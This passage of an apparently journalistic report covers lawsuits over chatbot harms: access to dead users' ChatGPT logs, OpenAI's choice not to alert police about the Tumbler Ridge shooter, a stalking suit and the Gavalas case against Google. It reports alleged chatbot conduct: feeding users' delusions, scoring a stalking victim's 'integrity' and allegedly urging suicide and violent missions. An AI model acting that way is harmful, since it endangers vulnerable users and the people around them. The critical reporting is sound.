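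Living users can download their history from ChatGPT's settings or make a formal request for their data. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, a formal request involves an identity check, and someone acting for a user needs the user's signed permission. Relatives of a dead user are unlikely to have that permission, so their access may depend on whether they know the passcode to the user's phone.

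OpenAI does not appear to have published a policy on giving relatives a dead user's chats, and there is no sign that the lawsuits have changed this. Its help page *Deleting your ChatGPT account* says that people without access to the account holder's email can ask for help deleting the account. This helps bereaved families who need to cancel a subscription, but deletion could also destroy evidence, and OpenAI has not described how relatives can request a copy of the chats.

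US law gives families limited help in getting a dead relative's chat logs. The personal website veda.ng describes a 2017 case, *Ajemian v. Yahoo*, in which the highest court in Massachusetts held that federal privacy law allows an email provider to give a dead user's messages to the estate's representatives but does not require it to. Many states have since adopted a model law on executors' access to online accounts. It gives priority to any choice the user made in the company's own settings, then the user's will, then the company's terms of service. Google and Apple let users nominate someone to receive their data after death. OpenAI has no equivalent, so if a user left no instructions, the executor has to rely on its terms of service, which say nothing useful about death.

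In October 2026 OpenAI began letting users lock chosen chats with a PIN. *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026) reports that locked chats disappear from the user's history and search results, that OpenAI still stores them as before, and that forgetting the PIN could erase them for good. Parents who searched a child's phone, as the Raines did, might never see the locked chats.

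### How long the records last

OpenAI keeps saved and archived chats until the user deletes them. A deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI erases it from its systems within 30 days, according to *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*. The company makes exceptions for legal and security reasons, and for text it has already separated from the user's identity. That text would be of little use to a family, because nobody could readily match it to their relative. Temporary chats never appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary Chat FAQ*.

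*One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a memory summary built from a chat can survive for 30 days after the user deletes the chat. An investigator might then find ChatGPT's conclusions about a person without being able to read what the person wrote.

These periods are short for a grieving family. If someone deletes a conversation three weeks before dying, relatives have about nine days to ask OpenAI to keep it, and they may not know it existed. US litigants must preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, but OpenAI can't expect one over a death it hasn't heard about. Plaintiffs have begun asking early for logs to be preserved. eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* reports that a woman suing over an alleged stalker sought an order to preserve his complete chat logs.

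Soelberg's deleted chats may have survived because of *The New York Times*'s unrelated copyright suit against OpenAI. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) describes how the judge in that suit ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep and separate output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered ordinary users' conversations, including those they had asked OpenAI to erase. The company's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September, and Soelberg died in August, so OpenAI probably had to keep anything he deleted in his last weeks, although that doesn't mean either estate can obtain it.

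In July 2026, the news publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs and hiding for two years that it had tools for searching its data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If the court agrees, lawyers in the death cases will have good reason to ask what data OpenAI has kept and how it can search that data.

### Privacy after death

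OpenAI fought the 2025 preservation order on privacy grounds, and it had a strong case because the order covered the private conversations of a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the newspapers' lawsuit. During the dispute, Altman called for an "AI privilege" that would protect conversations with a chatbot much as the law protects those with a doctor or lawyer (VentureBeat, *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege*).

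The comparison with doctors also helps the families. Doctors must keep records for years, and after a patient dies, the estate's representative can usually get them. Doctor-patient confidentiality coexists with rules that let people investigate a suspicious death.

Techdirt, a technology blog, argues that making companies liable leads to more surveillance, noting that OpenAI responded to a lawsuit and public anger by describing how staff review the chats of users who may harm others. This objection is serious against scanning everyone's messages or storing a risk score for every user, but weaker against giving an estate a conversation that OpenAI already holds, which requires no new monitoring. Two users allege in a proposed class action that contractors already review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

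Even so, relatives should not automatically get everything. A teenager might have told ChatGPT about abuse by the parent who is now asking for the chats. Soelberg's conversations contain accusations against friends who are presumably still alive. The longer a company keeps these logs, the more likely they are to leak or change hands, as happened when Character.AI sold its users' chats.

OpenAI could avoid much of this by freezing an account when it receives credible notice of a death or serious injury, keeping the associated safety records, and letting a court decide who may read them. This would affect one account at a time, whereas the copyright order covered nearly every consumer's deleted chats. It would not recover conversations that OpenAI had already erased, but keeping everyone's deleted chats for years to prevent such losses seems excessive.

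### Reconstructing an incident

To work out why ChatGPT allegedly told Soelberg that the printer was watching him, an investigator would need the conversation before that reply, the memory entries that the system loaded, any instructions from OpenAI that the user could not see, and the exact version of the model, because a reply depends on all of these. The name "GPT-4o" does not identify the version, since OpenAI updated the model several times, and Seeborg's ruling mistakenly calls it "GPT-o4".

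With those materials and a working copy of the model, the investigator could replay the conversation up to the message about the printer and generate the next reply 100 times. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the replies would vary. If 80 of them endorsed the surveillance theory, the model was prone to this failure in that situation, whereas if only one did, Soelberg had received a rare reply. Repeating the test without the memory entries would show whether they had made such replies more likely.

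The investigator would also want OpenAI's safety records, including the classifier scores from the time, the cut-offs then in use, any flags, and a log of who reviewed the account and what they decided. A message about a blinking printer contains no threat and no mention of suicide, so it may have scored low in every category. If so, OpenAI's classifiers didn't cover that kind of warning sign. If the account was flagged and nobody read the flags, its review process failed.

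Timestamps would also help date the deaths. Courthouse News gives 3 August, two days before police found the bodies, while Hagens Berman gives 5 August. The time of Soelberg's last message could narrow the range and show how close to the killing he was still using ChatGPT.

Researchers could do some of this work without a lawsuit if OpenAI let them. Laura Reiley, a journalist whose daughter Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, has asked the company to give researchers access to dead users' conversations. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that OpenAI responded by citing its work with clinicians on stronger safeguards. The company does not appear to have agreed to her request.

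## Tumbler Ridge and the stalking suit: when to warn police or victims

Outsiders don't know whether anyone at OpenAI read Stein-Erik Soelberg's conversations before he killed his mother. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI says its staff reviewed the future shooter's account. They banned her but did not tell the police.

### The sequence of events

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and the company shut it down. She also used a second account, which OpenAI did not notice.

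On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, according to the authorities. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and a teacher before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI came forward to the police after the shooting, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). The public learned of the ban ten days after the attack, through reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Canadian ministers called OpenAI executives to Ottawa on 24 February. Two days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, sent AI minister Evan Solomon a letter that remains the company's fullest account of its decision.

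The parents of a critically wounded girl sued on 9 March. In late April Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) published the letter in full. Families of seven victims sued in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April, and 30 more people who were at the school followed on 2 September. The province of British Columbia sued in California on 21 September.

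### What OpenAI confirms and what it denies

O'Leary's letter establishes several facts that would normally take months of discovery. The main allegations come from the families' complaints, as described in *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Bond and Michigan Public, 2026).

| Point | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the flag | A breach of its usage policy | "Gun violence activity and planning" |
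| Staff review | Staff considered a police referral and found no credible and imminent planning | Investigators found a credible threat to real people and urged the company to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) |
| Decision not to refer | The case fell below the company's threshold | Leaders overruled the investigators |
| Who decided | Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was not involved, and public relations played no part | Lehane or someone under him decided, and Altman approved |
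| Second account | OpenAI discovered it only after the shooting | OpenAI failed to act when she opened it |

The most serious allegation is that trained investigators wanted to call the police and their superiors stopped them. The press had already reported a version of this. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, some recommended telling the police, and leaders overruled them.

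That is a weaker claim than the families' lawyers make in the lawsuits, which present the recommendation as the investigation team's conclusion. If a few people in a group of twelve argued for a referral, that would be a normal disagreement about a hard case. OpenAI would have much more to explain if the whole team agreed and an executive refused. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province also alleges leaders rejected an internal recommendation, but the province may be relying on the same reports as everyone else.

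The allegation about Lehane appeared only in the September complaints, and the lawyers made it on information and belief. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that investigators reported to Lehane. He also called it "completely untrue" that political or public relations factors played a part. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, so he is well placed to know who made the decision, but he is also defending his own departments.

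Kwon's denial deserves some weight because it is specific enough that a few internal messages could disprove it. But neither Kwon, in the statement as Bond quotes it, nor O'Leary says that the reviewers agreed with one another. O'Leary wrote that "we did not identify" planning that met the threshold, which she could have written whether the team was unanimous or had been overruled.

The answer affects what OpenAI needed to fix. If reviewers applied the rule and found that the case didn't meet it, the rule was too strict. If they found that it did and someone above them disagreed, loosening the rule won't help much, because the same person could still say no. Most of the changes OpenAI has announced are to the rule.

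The flagged conversations are not public, so nobody outside the company can yet judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence staff had in June 2025. When British Columbia's government announced that it had hired lawyers to pursue the company, it said the conversations contained "explicit, flagged threats" (Government of British Columbia). That is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's description. A judge or jury would need to read the conversations and the reviewers' notes from the time.

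### The threshold for calling the police

OpenAI decided not to call the police because it judged that the account fell short of its standard, an "imminent and credible risk" that the user would seriously injure someone else (quoted in Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). OpenAI does not appear to have published a definition of "imminent" or "credible". In ordinary use, a threat is credible if the person making it seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if the harm is about to happen.

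The word "imminent" works badly for an attack that someone plans over many months, even though a long delay gives the police more time to intervene. The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who had foreseen it exactly could still have concluded in June that it was not imminent. The word does make sense for a user who writes that he is driving to his ex-wife's house.

OpenAI has kept the phrase but changed how its staff apply it. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose a risk without discussing the "target, means, and timing" of an attack. Presumably, the old practice gave those three details a lot of weight. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI's public wording has also become firmer. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI told users in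 2025 that it might contact the police about an imminent threat. By April 2026, OpenAI said that it does notify them.

O'Leary also wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI "would refer" the June 2025 account to the police if the company discovered it today. That may well be true, but OpenAI made this judgement two weeks after the shooting, knowing what the user had gone on to do. For a fairer test, OpenAI could mix her account into a batch of old flagged accounts and ask experts who don't know which is hers to decide which ones to refer. The number of other accounts they referred would matter too, since a rule loose enough to catch every future attacker would also refer many harmless people to the police.

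O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its referral protocol "over the past several months". Global News repeatedly asked for the exact date but did not get one. If the new criteria were in use before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence and, by its own reasoning, would then have referred Van Rootselaar's while she was still alive. Failing to recheck those accounts would be harder to excuse than the decision in June, because staff would only have had to review past bans.

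Solomon later asked for this kind of review. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon wanted OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year for referral to the RCMP. OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of any such review.

Canada has obtained some outside scrutiny of OpenAI. The company promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, and in April Solomon announced that the country's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). According to the legal clinic CIPPIC, Solomon and Altman had also discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to tell the police. That would be much more useful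 than access to protocols, because the June 2025 protocol might have looked sensible on paper.

### How banned users come back

OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, including people banned for violence, but it missed Van Rootselaar's second account. O'Leary wrote that the company found the account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public, and then gave it to the police. Something in the account must have connected it to her once staff knew whom to look for. OpenAI has not explained what that was, or why the automated system had not made the connection.

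Online services usually look for returning users by comparing email addresses, phone numbers, payment cards, devices and network addresses. A person can change most of these. Sewell Setzer, at 14, got back into Character.AI with a new email address and his mother's computer. With stricter matching, a ban on one student could shut out others, because members of a household often share a computer and a whole school may share a network.

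An identity check on every new account would make bans much harder to evade, but OpenAI would have to collect documents from hundreds of millions of people to stop a small number. It could instead ask for identification only when a new account resembles one it has banned for violence. This would miss some banned users and annoy some innocent people, though far fewer innocent people than a universal check would.

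OpenAI could also have detected Van Rootselaar without linking her accounts. She kept talking to ChatGPT on the second account, and if she returned to the same subjects, the classifiers had another chance to flag her. OpenAI said it did not know about the account, so either the conversations raised no flag, or they raised one and nobody realised who she was. O'Leary promised both better detection of repeat offenders and periodic checks on the thresholds for spotting violent activity, so OpenAI may have had doubts about both.

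A ban can also make a user harder to monitor. It stops ChatGPT from helping the user, which is a good reason to impose one, but it also tells the user that someone has noticed. The user can then move to a new account or a rival chatbot, where staff don't have the earlier warning. Still, not every ban for violence should lead to a call to the police. A mistaken referral can bring officers to someone's door, which is worse than losing an account, so it is reasonable to require more evidence for a referral than for a ban. But when staff have seriously considered a referral and decided against it, the company should at least review the case later.

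### A ban reversed on appeal

OpenAI restores some banned users' accounts, so they don't need to open a second one. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint in a stalking suit that Edelson PC filed on 9 April for a San Francisco woman, describes how this happened with her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur. The firm also represents the Raines and the Tumbler Ridge families.

Doe's lawyers allege that GPT-4o convinced the man that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him, including from helicopters. When Doe urged him to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had rated him "a level 10 in sanity". ChatGPT also produced dozens of psychological reports on her in clinical language. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and gave her 26%. He sent some of this material to her family, friends and colleagues.

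On 28 August 2025 OpenAI told him that it was deactivating his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and later that day the company replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the ban and would not consider further appeals. The next day it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, apologised and restored it.

The evidence for these dates is quite good. Doe does not have the user's chat logs, but he blind-copied her on his emails, so her lawyers can quote OpenAI's messages directly. OpenAI did not explain in those messages why it reversed its decision or what the reviewer saw.

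The emails don't support the lawyers' claim that the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" when it was reviewed in August. Their source is a screenshot the user sent Doe on about 25 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI restored the account. The conversations may date from before the review, but the lawyers don't show that they do.

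OpenAI may have been right to reverse the weapons ban. The man was writing obsessively about breathing, asphyxiation and aerosols, and a classifier could easily mistake that for an interest in chemical weapons. His later arrest was for alleged bomb threats and assault, so it is weak evidence of what he had been typing in August. If the flag was a false alarm, the reviewer was right about weapons but missed a different danger in the same account, a delusional man's fixation on a real woman.

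His emails over the following days should have made that danger easier to see. In one email, he complained that his paid subscription had not come back and sent OpenAI's safety team a link to a ChatGPT report that scored Doe under her full name. According to the lawyers, staff treated this email as a login problem and asked for a screen recording if the problem continued. He replied that he was producing 215 scientific papers so fast that he had no time to read them, and begged someone to call him about "a matter of life or death". The lawyers say OpenAI then restored his full paid access.

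### Warnings from outside the chat

Doe herself wrote to OpenAI's safety team and customer support on 13 November 2025. She named the man, gave his email address, called him her stalker, explained what he was doing with ChatGPT and asked for a permanent ban. Support replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing it. Her lawyers say she never heard anything more.

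The voicemails became threatening. On 31 December, the lawyers allege, he used ChatGPT to encode a message suggesting that she might be dead, and sent it to her and her relatives with instructions to decode it. The police arrested him in January. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but an order on 8 April freed him because the state had not transferred him there in time.

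OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Doe sued the next day. If the November emails are genuine, the company had known about the alleged stalking for almost five months. Its statement could still be accurate if "the situation" means the alleged stalker's imminent release, but that would not explain why it left the account open in November.

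OpenAI could have acted on Doe's report without predicting violence, because its usage policies already banned harassment and scoring people on their personal traits. Staff could have confirmed that the user had done both by reading the report about Doe that he had sent them in August. Banning him would have been a much easier decision than calling the police about Van Rootselaar.

On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn of San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until a hearing on 6 May, and to give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. This was an emergency order, made without finding that OpenAI had done anything wrong, and the company had already suspended the account. Doe's lawyers obtained the order for her alleged stalker's logs within days of suing, whereas Suzanne Adams's estate says OpenAI refused to give it her killer's conversations. This is probably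 because Doe was still in danger. News coverage does not appear to report what happened at the May hearing.

Kahn's order applied to an account rather than a person, so its effect also depended on whether OpenAI could recognise the man if he opened another.

Paul Hebert, a ChatGPT user who founded the AI Recovery Collective, sued OpenAI on 6 May without a lawyer. He alleges that he sent the company four written notices about suicide between June and August 2025 and got no reply, according to TechObserver's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*. He also alleges that in May 2025 GPT-4o told him to lock himself in at home while he had a gun.

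The evidence here is limited to one man's complaint and a trade publication's summary of it. The notices should still be easy to check, because he and OpenAI should both have copies. He says OpenAI acknowledged his request for his personal data within 43 seconds but had not fulfilled it more than four months later. An acknowledgement that fast was presumably automatic, so it doesn't show that anyone read the request.

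The classifiers and review process OpenAI has described cover what people type into ChatGPT. Emails to customer support go to different staff, who may be unable to see the user's earlier flags and lack the authority to suspend an account. If Doe's account is right, the company had a weapons flag, several disturbed emails and a report from the alleged victim, and apparently nobody connected them. Linking those records would not require any new monitoring of conversations.

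People can lie in outside reports, a weakness that classifiers don't have. A stalker could report his victim to get her banned or have strangers read her chats. OpenAI would therefore need to check a report before acting on it, but here it could have searched the reported account for the woman's name. If it found serious evidence, it could suspend the account while it investigated further. A suspension would be modest and reversible, although it might anger an unstable user.

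### A therapist's duty and a chatbot company's

Doe wants the court to make OpenAI warn people whom its records identify as targets. The nearest precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. Prosenjit Poddar, a student, had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

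The law does not normally require people to protect a stranger from someone else's violence, but the court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with their patients. If a therapist concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have concluded it by professional standards, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. That can mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking another step.

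California later limited the duty. Under its statute, a therapist can be liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The state's Supreme Court had already set a similar limit in 1980, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. A young offender in the county's custody had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and after his release he killed one. The court held that the county had no duty to warn because he had not identified a particular victim.

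These rules fit the chatbot cases unevenly. Doe was easy to identify, since the reports used her full name, but she already knew he was dangerous. A warning about a conversation called "Violence list expansion" might have helped her obtain a protective order sooner, though she had asked for a ban. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the public doesn't know whether Van Rootselaar named anyone to ChatGPT. If she wrote only about shooting people at a school, even a therapist might have had no duty under *Thompson*, and the police would have been the only sensible people to tell. Soelberg's published chats contain no threat against his mother, so such a duty would probably not have saved her.

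OpenAI's threshold is stricter than California's rule for therapists because it requires the danger to be imminent, but looser because it doesn't require an identifiable victim.

The comparison with a therapist is weak in some respects. A therapist has clinical training and a limited number of patients, and can ask a follow-up question or arrange for someone to go to hospital, while OpenAI's reviewers see text from strangers. But the reviewers have a complete transcript, whereas a therapist often works from notes and memory.

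The plaintiffs can also argue that OpenAI helped to create the danger, much as in Judge Conway's negligence ruling in *Garcia*. This argument doesn't depend on treating OpenAI as a therapist. It fits Doe's case because ChatGPT allegedly wrote the reports her stalker used against her. The Tumbler Ridge families also make it, alleging that GPT-4o was built to accept and elaborate on violent ideas, though they will need the conversations to prove it.

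### The case against compulsory reporting

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, supports laws that would make companies report violent threats. He told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". Marple left before the June 2025 decision, so he can describe how the team worked but not what happened in this case. His argument about incentives is still good, because under a voluntary policy the company sets the threshold for reporting, applies it and decides whether anyone outside hears about a refusal to report.

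The opponents' best argument is also about incentives. A company may face dozens of lawsuits and a national scandal if it fails to report a future killer, but little more than an angry customer if it reports a harmless novelist. If the duty to report were broad and the penalties serious, cautious companies would report almost anything. Police would have more reports to read and might take the dangerous cases less seriously.

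Police visits can also do harm. Officers may arrive armed at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, with only a few lines of text to go on. In cases like Doe's, a man who already believes that helicopters are watching him will probably take a police visit as proof, and he may become more dangerous to the victim if he guesses who reported him. Quietly suspending his account and warning the victim might be safer than sending police.

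People also tell chatbots about violent thoughts they have no wish to act on. Someone with distressing, unwanted thoughts about hurting a child may be looking for help and would be terrified of the police. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR for an April story that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them. He also doubts that lawsuits are the right way to regulate speech, since the cause of an atrocity is often unclear.

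A duty based on what a company actually knows could discourage it from looking for threats. If OpenAI became liable only when an employee read a threat, its safest course might be to employ fewer reviewers. *Tarasoff* avoids this by also covering what a therapist should have realised. But that standard could push a chatbot company to read far more private conversations.

A narrow duty avoids much of this. It could apply when a company's reviewers conclude that a user poses a serious threat of violence, even if they can't predict when it will happen. The company would tell a specialised police contact, or the potential victim if a police visit would make things worse. Managers who overruled a reviewer's recommendation would have to record their reasons for an outside inspector. The duty would require no extra scanning, and it directly addresses what the families allege. It would not help if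 reviewers never saw the account, and it might make some reviewers more reluctant to record a firm conclusion.

Geist prefers transparency to compulsory reporting, but the two are compatible. OpenAI could already publish the number of referrals, refusals and false alarms, which would be useful under either approach.

### Canadian courts and Bill C-34

A court must decide where the Tumbler Ridge cases should be heard before it can consider whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. OpenAI has filed dozens of motions asking the California court to dismiss the cases so that they can proceed in British Columbia. The company argues that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools, as quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). It also argues that a California court could not compel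 many of the witnesses or much of the evidence on causation, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

That is a reasonable argument about the shooting itself, and the list indicates whom else OpenAI may blame. The argument is less persuasive about the decision not to call the police, which people at OpenAI made and its records should document. British Columbia itself chose to sue in California, which weakened the argument further. News outlets have not reported a ruling on the motions so far.

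The location could matter a great deal to the families. Lee, a lawyer, writes in *British Columbia is suing OpenAI* that the province's Family Compensation Act sharply limits what relatives can recover when a child is killed. Canadian law recognises that someone who creates or controls a source of danger may have to warn the people at risk, but Lee notes that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company has that duty when it identifies a dangerous user.

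Canada's federal government has proposed Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Act with duties for chatbot services. The bill had not become law by 19 October, when the justice minister tabled a statement on the constitutional rights it may affect. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among those rights. The shooting does not appear to have led to any other new law that compels chatbot companies to report threats to the police.

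Parliament's official summary of Bill C-34 describes measures "to ensure intervention in crisis situations". A critical Epoch Times article, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, explains that services would have to refer conversations about suicide, self-harm or harming others to an appropriate crisis service. It suggests that this could include the RCMP and expects companies to report too much. The concern is fair, because the bill apparently gives no framework for deciding which service is appropriate. A crisis line can help a frightened user but can do little about one who has decided to kill people and doesn't want to talk.

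British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

For threats to other people, the bill would mainly require disclosure. Each company would have to give a new regulator a safety plan that includes its criteria and process for telling the police when a user may kill or seriously injure someone. According to the Epoch Times article, this requirement applies only if the company has such a process, so a company that never calls the police could apparently comply by saying so.

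## Gavalas v. Google: the Gemini case

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025, a few days after a trip to the area around Miami International Airport. His father, Joel, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in federal court in San Jose, California, on 4 March 2026. The lawsuit alleges that Gemini sent Jonathan, who was armed, on that trip. OpenAI has described when its staff will call the police, but Google does not appear to have published a comparable account for Gemini.

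*Gavalas* was apparently the first wrongful death suit over Gemini, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). Google had already been a defendant in *Garcia*, but that case concerned another company's app. Edelson PC represents both Joel Gavalas and the Raines, so some similarities between the two complaints may come from the lawyers rather than the products.

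### Two months of conversations

Gavalas worked with his father in the family's debt-relief business and was going through a divorce. He first used Gemini for shopping and help with writing. According to Jay Edelson in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026), he had turned to it for comfort and to talk about video games. The Decoder, drawing on the lawsuit and on chat transcripts seen by the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that he had no documented history of mental health problems.

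His lawyers allege that the conversations changed in August 2025, after he began speaking to Gemini aloud. He came to believe that it was a conscious superintelligence and his wife, and that someone was holding it captive in a warehouse near the airport. In late September he went there in tactical gear, carrying knives, to find a humanoid robot and intercept a truck, but the truck never appeared. According to the lawsuit, Gemini had told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" and destroy all records and witnesses.

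The lawyers allege that after several such missions failed, Gemini encouraged him to kill himself and described death as a "transference" that would bring them together. TIME reports that he said several times that he was afraid of dying, and that Gemini reassured him. Gemini also allegedly drafted a suicide note. His father found his body in a barricaded room.

The lawyers chose the quotations, as in the other cases, but his phone's location data could confirm much of the story about the airport. If the account is accurate, Gemini invented the plan and supplied real addresses, whereas the public evidence in the Tumbler Ridge and Soelberg cases doesn't show a chatbot proposing an attack. Training a model to refuse violent requests would not reliably prevent this, because the user may never make one.

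### Voice, memory and a persona

The lawsuit blames three features. The first is Gemini Live, the voice interface, which could detect emotion in a user's voice and respond in kind. A calm voice may help a distressed user calm down. But a voice that sounds worried or tender also makes it easier to believe that the system has feelings, and testers who read only the transcript would miss this effect.

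The second is automatic memory, which Google introduced in August 2025. It let Gemini draw on past conversations without the user asking. Without memory, a new conversation gives the user something like the second opinion that Allan Brooks got when he took his theory from ChatGPT to Gemini. If Gemini drew on earlier conversations about the captive wife and the missions, Gavalas was less likely to get a second opinion by starting a new one.

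The third is the persona, called Xia, and accounts differ on where it came from. The Decoder reports that Gavalas chose the name, while AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* summarises the complaint as alleging that the chatbot began using it for itself. If he asked for a role play, Google can argue that Gemini was following his lead, as it would in a story. That argument would be harder if the persona appeared unprompted. Either way, Gemini should have dropped the role once he seemed to be acting on it in the real world.

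9to5Google's *Google responds to wrongful death lawsuit in Gemini-related suicide* quotes the plaintiff's lawyers' allegation that Google designed Gemini never to break character. They will need internal documents to prove that. Google says Gemini told Gavalas that it was an AI, which would count against the allegation.

### The alleged 38 flags

According to International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*, the lawyers allege that the account produced 38 "sensitive query" flags and that nobody at Google reviewed them. AI Law Wiki adds that the flags related to self-harm and violence. But Angelo (2026) quotes the complaint as alleging that there was no self-harm detection, escalation or human intervention.

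Those statements are hard to reconcile if "flag" means that a system detected self-harm. A "sensitive query" label may have only changed how Gemini replied, for example by adding a hotline number, without sending the conversation to a reviewer. That would fit Google's statement that Gemini referred him to a hotline, but Google has not publicly explained the label.

It is also unclear how the lawyers counted the flags. They sued before discovery, so the number may come from data that Google lets users download, or from a later analysis of the chats, as may have happened in the Raine case. The dates also matter, because 38 flags spread over seven weeks would be about five a week, while a cluster in the last four days would have been a much clearer warning.

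Edelson was more cautious in his interview with O'Brien, saying it was not clear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached Google's human reviewers. The family knows that nobody contacted them, but without Google's records they probably can't find out whether an employee read the chats.

A reviewer who had read the chats in time would have had an easier decision than OpenAI's staff had in June 2025. A man heading to a named place with weapons, intending to stop a truck, would seem to meet even OpenAI's strict test of an imminent and credible risk.

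### Google's response

In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google offered its sympathy and said it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. It said its models generally do well in such conversations but "unfortunately AI models are not perfect". It also said Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline.

The first of those two safeguards was badly suited to Gavalas. He thought he was married to a conscious AI, so hearing that Gemini was an AI contradicted nothing he believed. He needed to hear that Gemini was not conscious and that there was no robot, no truck and no captive. Google did not say whether Gemini ever told him this.

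The hotline referrals carry more weight because they show that Gemini detected some of the danger, and a jury may give Google credit for them. But, as in the Raine case, they also suggest that the chatbot kept detecting a crisis. Google didn't say how many referrals there were or when they occurred, so outsiders can't tell whether Gemini referred him to a hotline in the final hours or only weeks earlier.

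Angelo notes that Google's statement also linked to an evaluation favourable to Gemini 3. Gavalas was using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the month after he died.

In mid-May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the claims are really about what the chatbot wrote, even though the complaint describes design features (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). Google said courts have usually declined to apply product liability to ideas and words, partly to avoid difficult First Amendment questions. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Google also called the claim under California's unfair competition law unsupported.

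Google's argument is fairly strong against the claim about Gemini's persona, because the persona consists almost entirely of words. It is weaker against the claims about memory, emotion detection and the lack of human review, because engineers chose those features separately from anything Gemini wrote. Judge Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia*, but her ruling doesn't bind a court in California. News coverage up to early December reports no ruling on Google's motion.

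### What Google publishes about Gemini's safety

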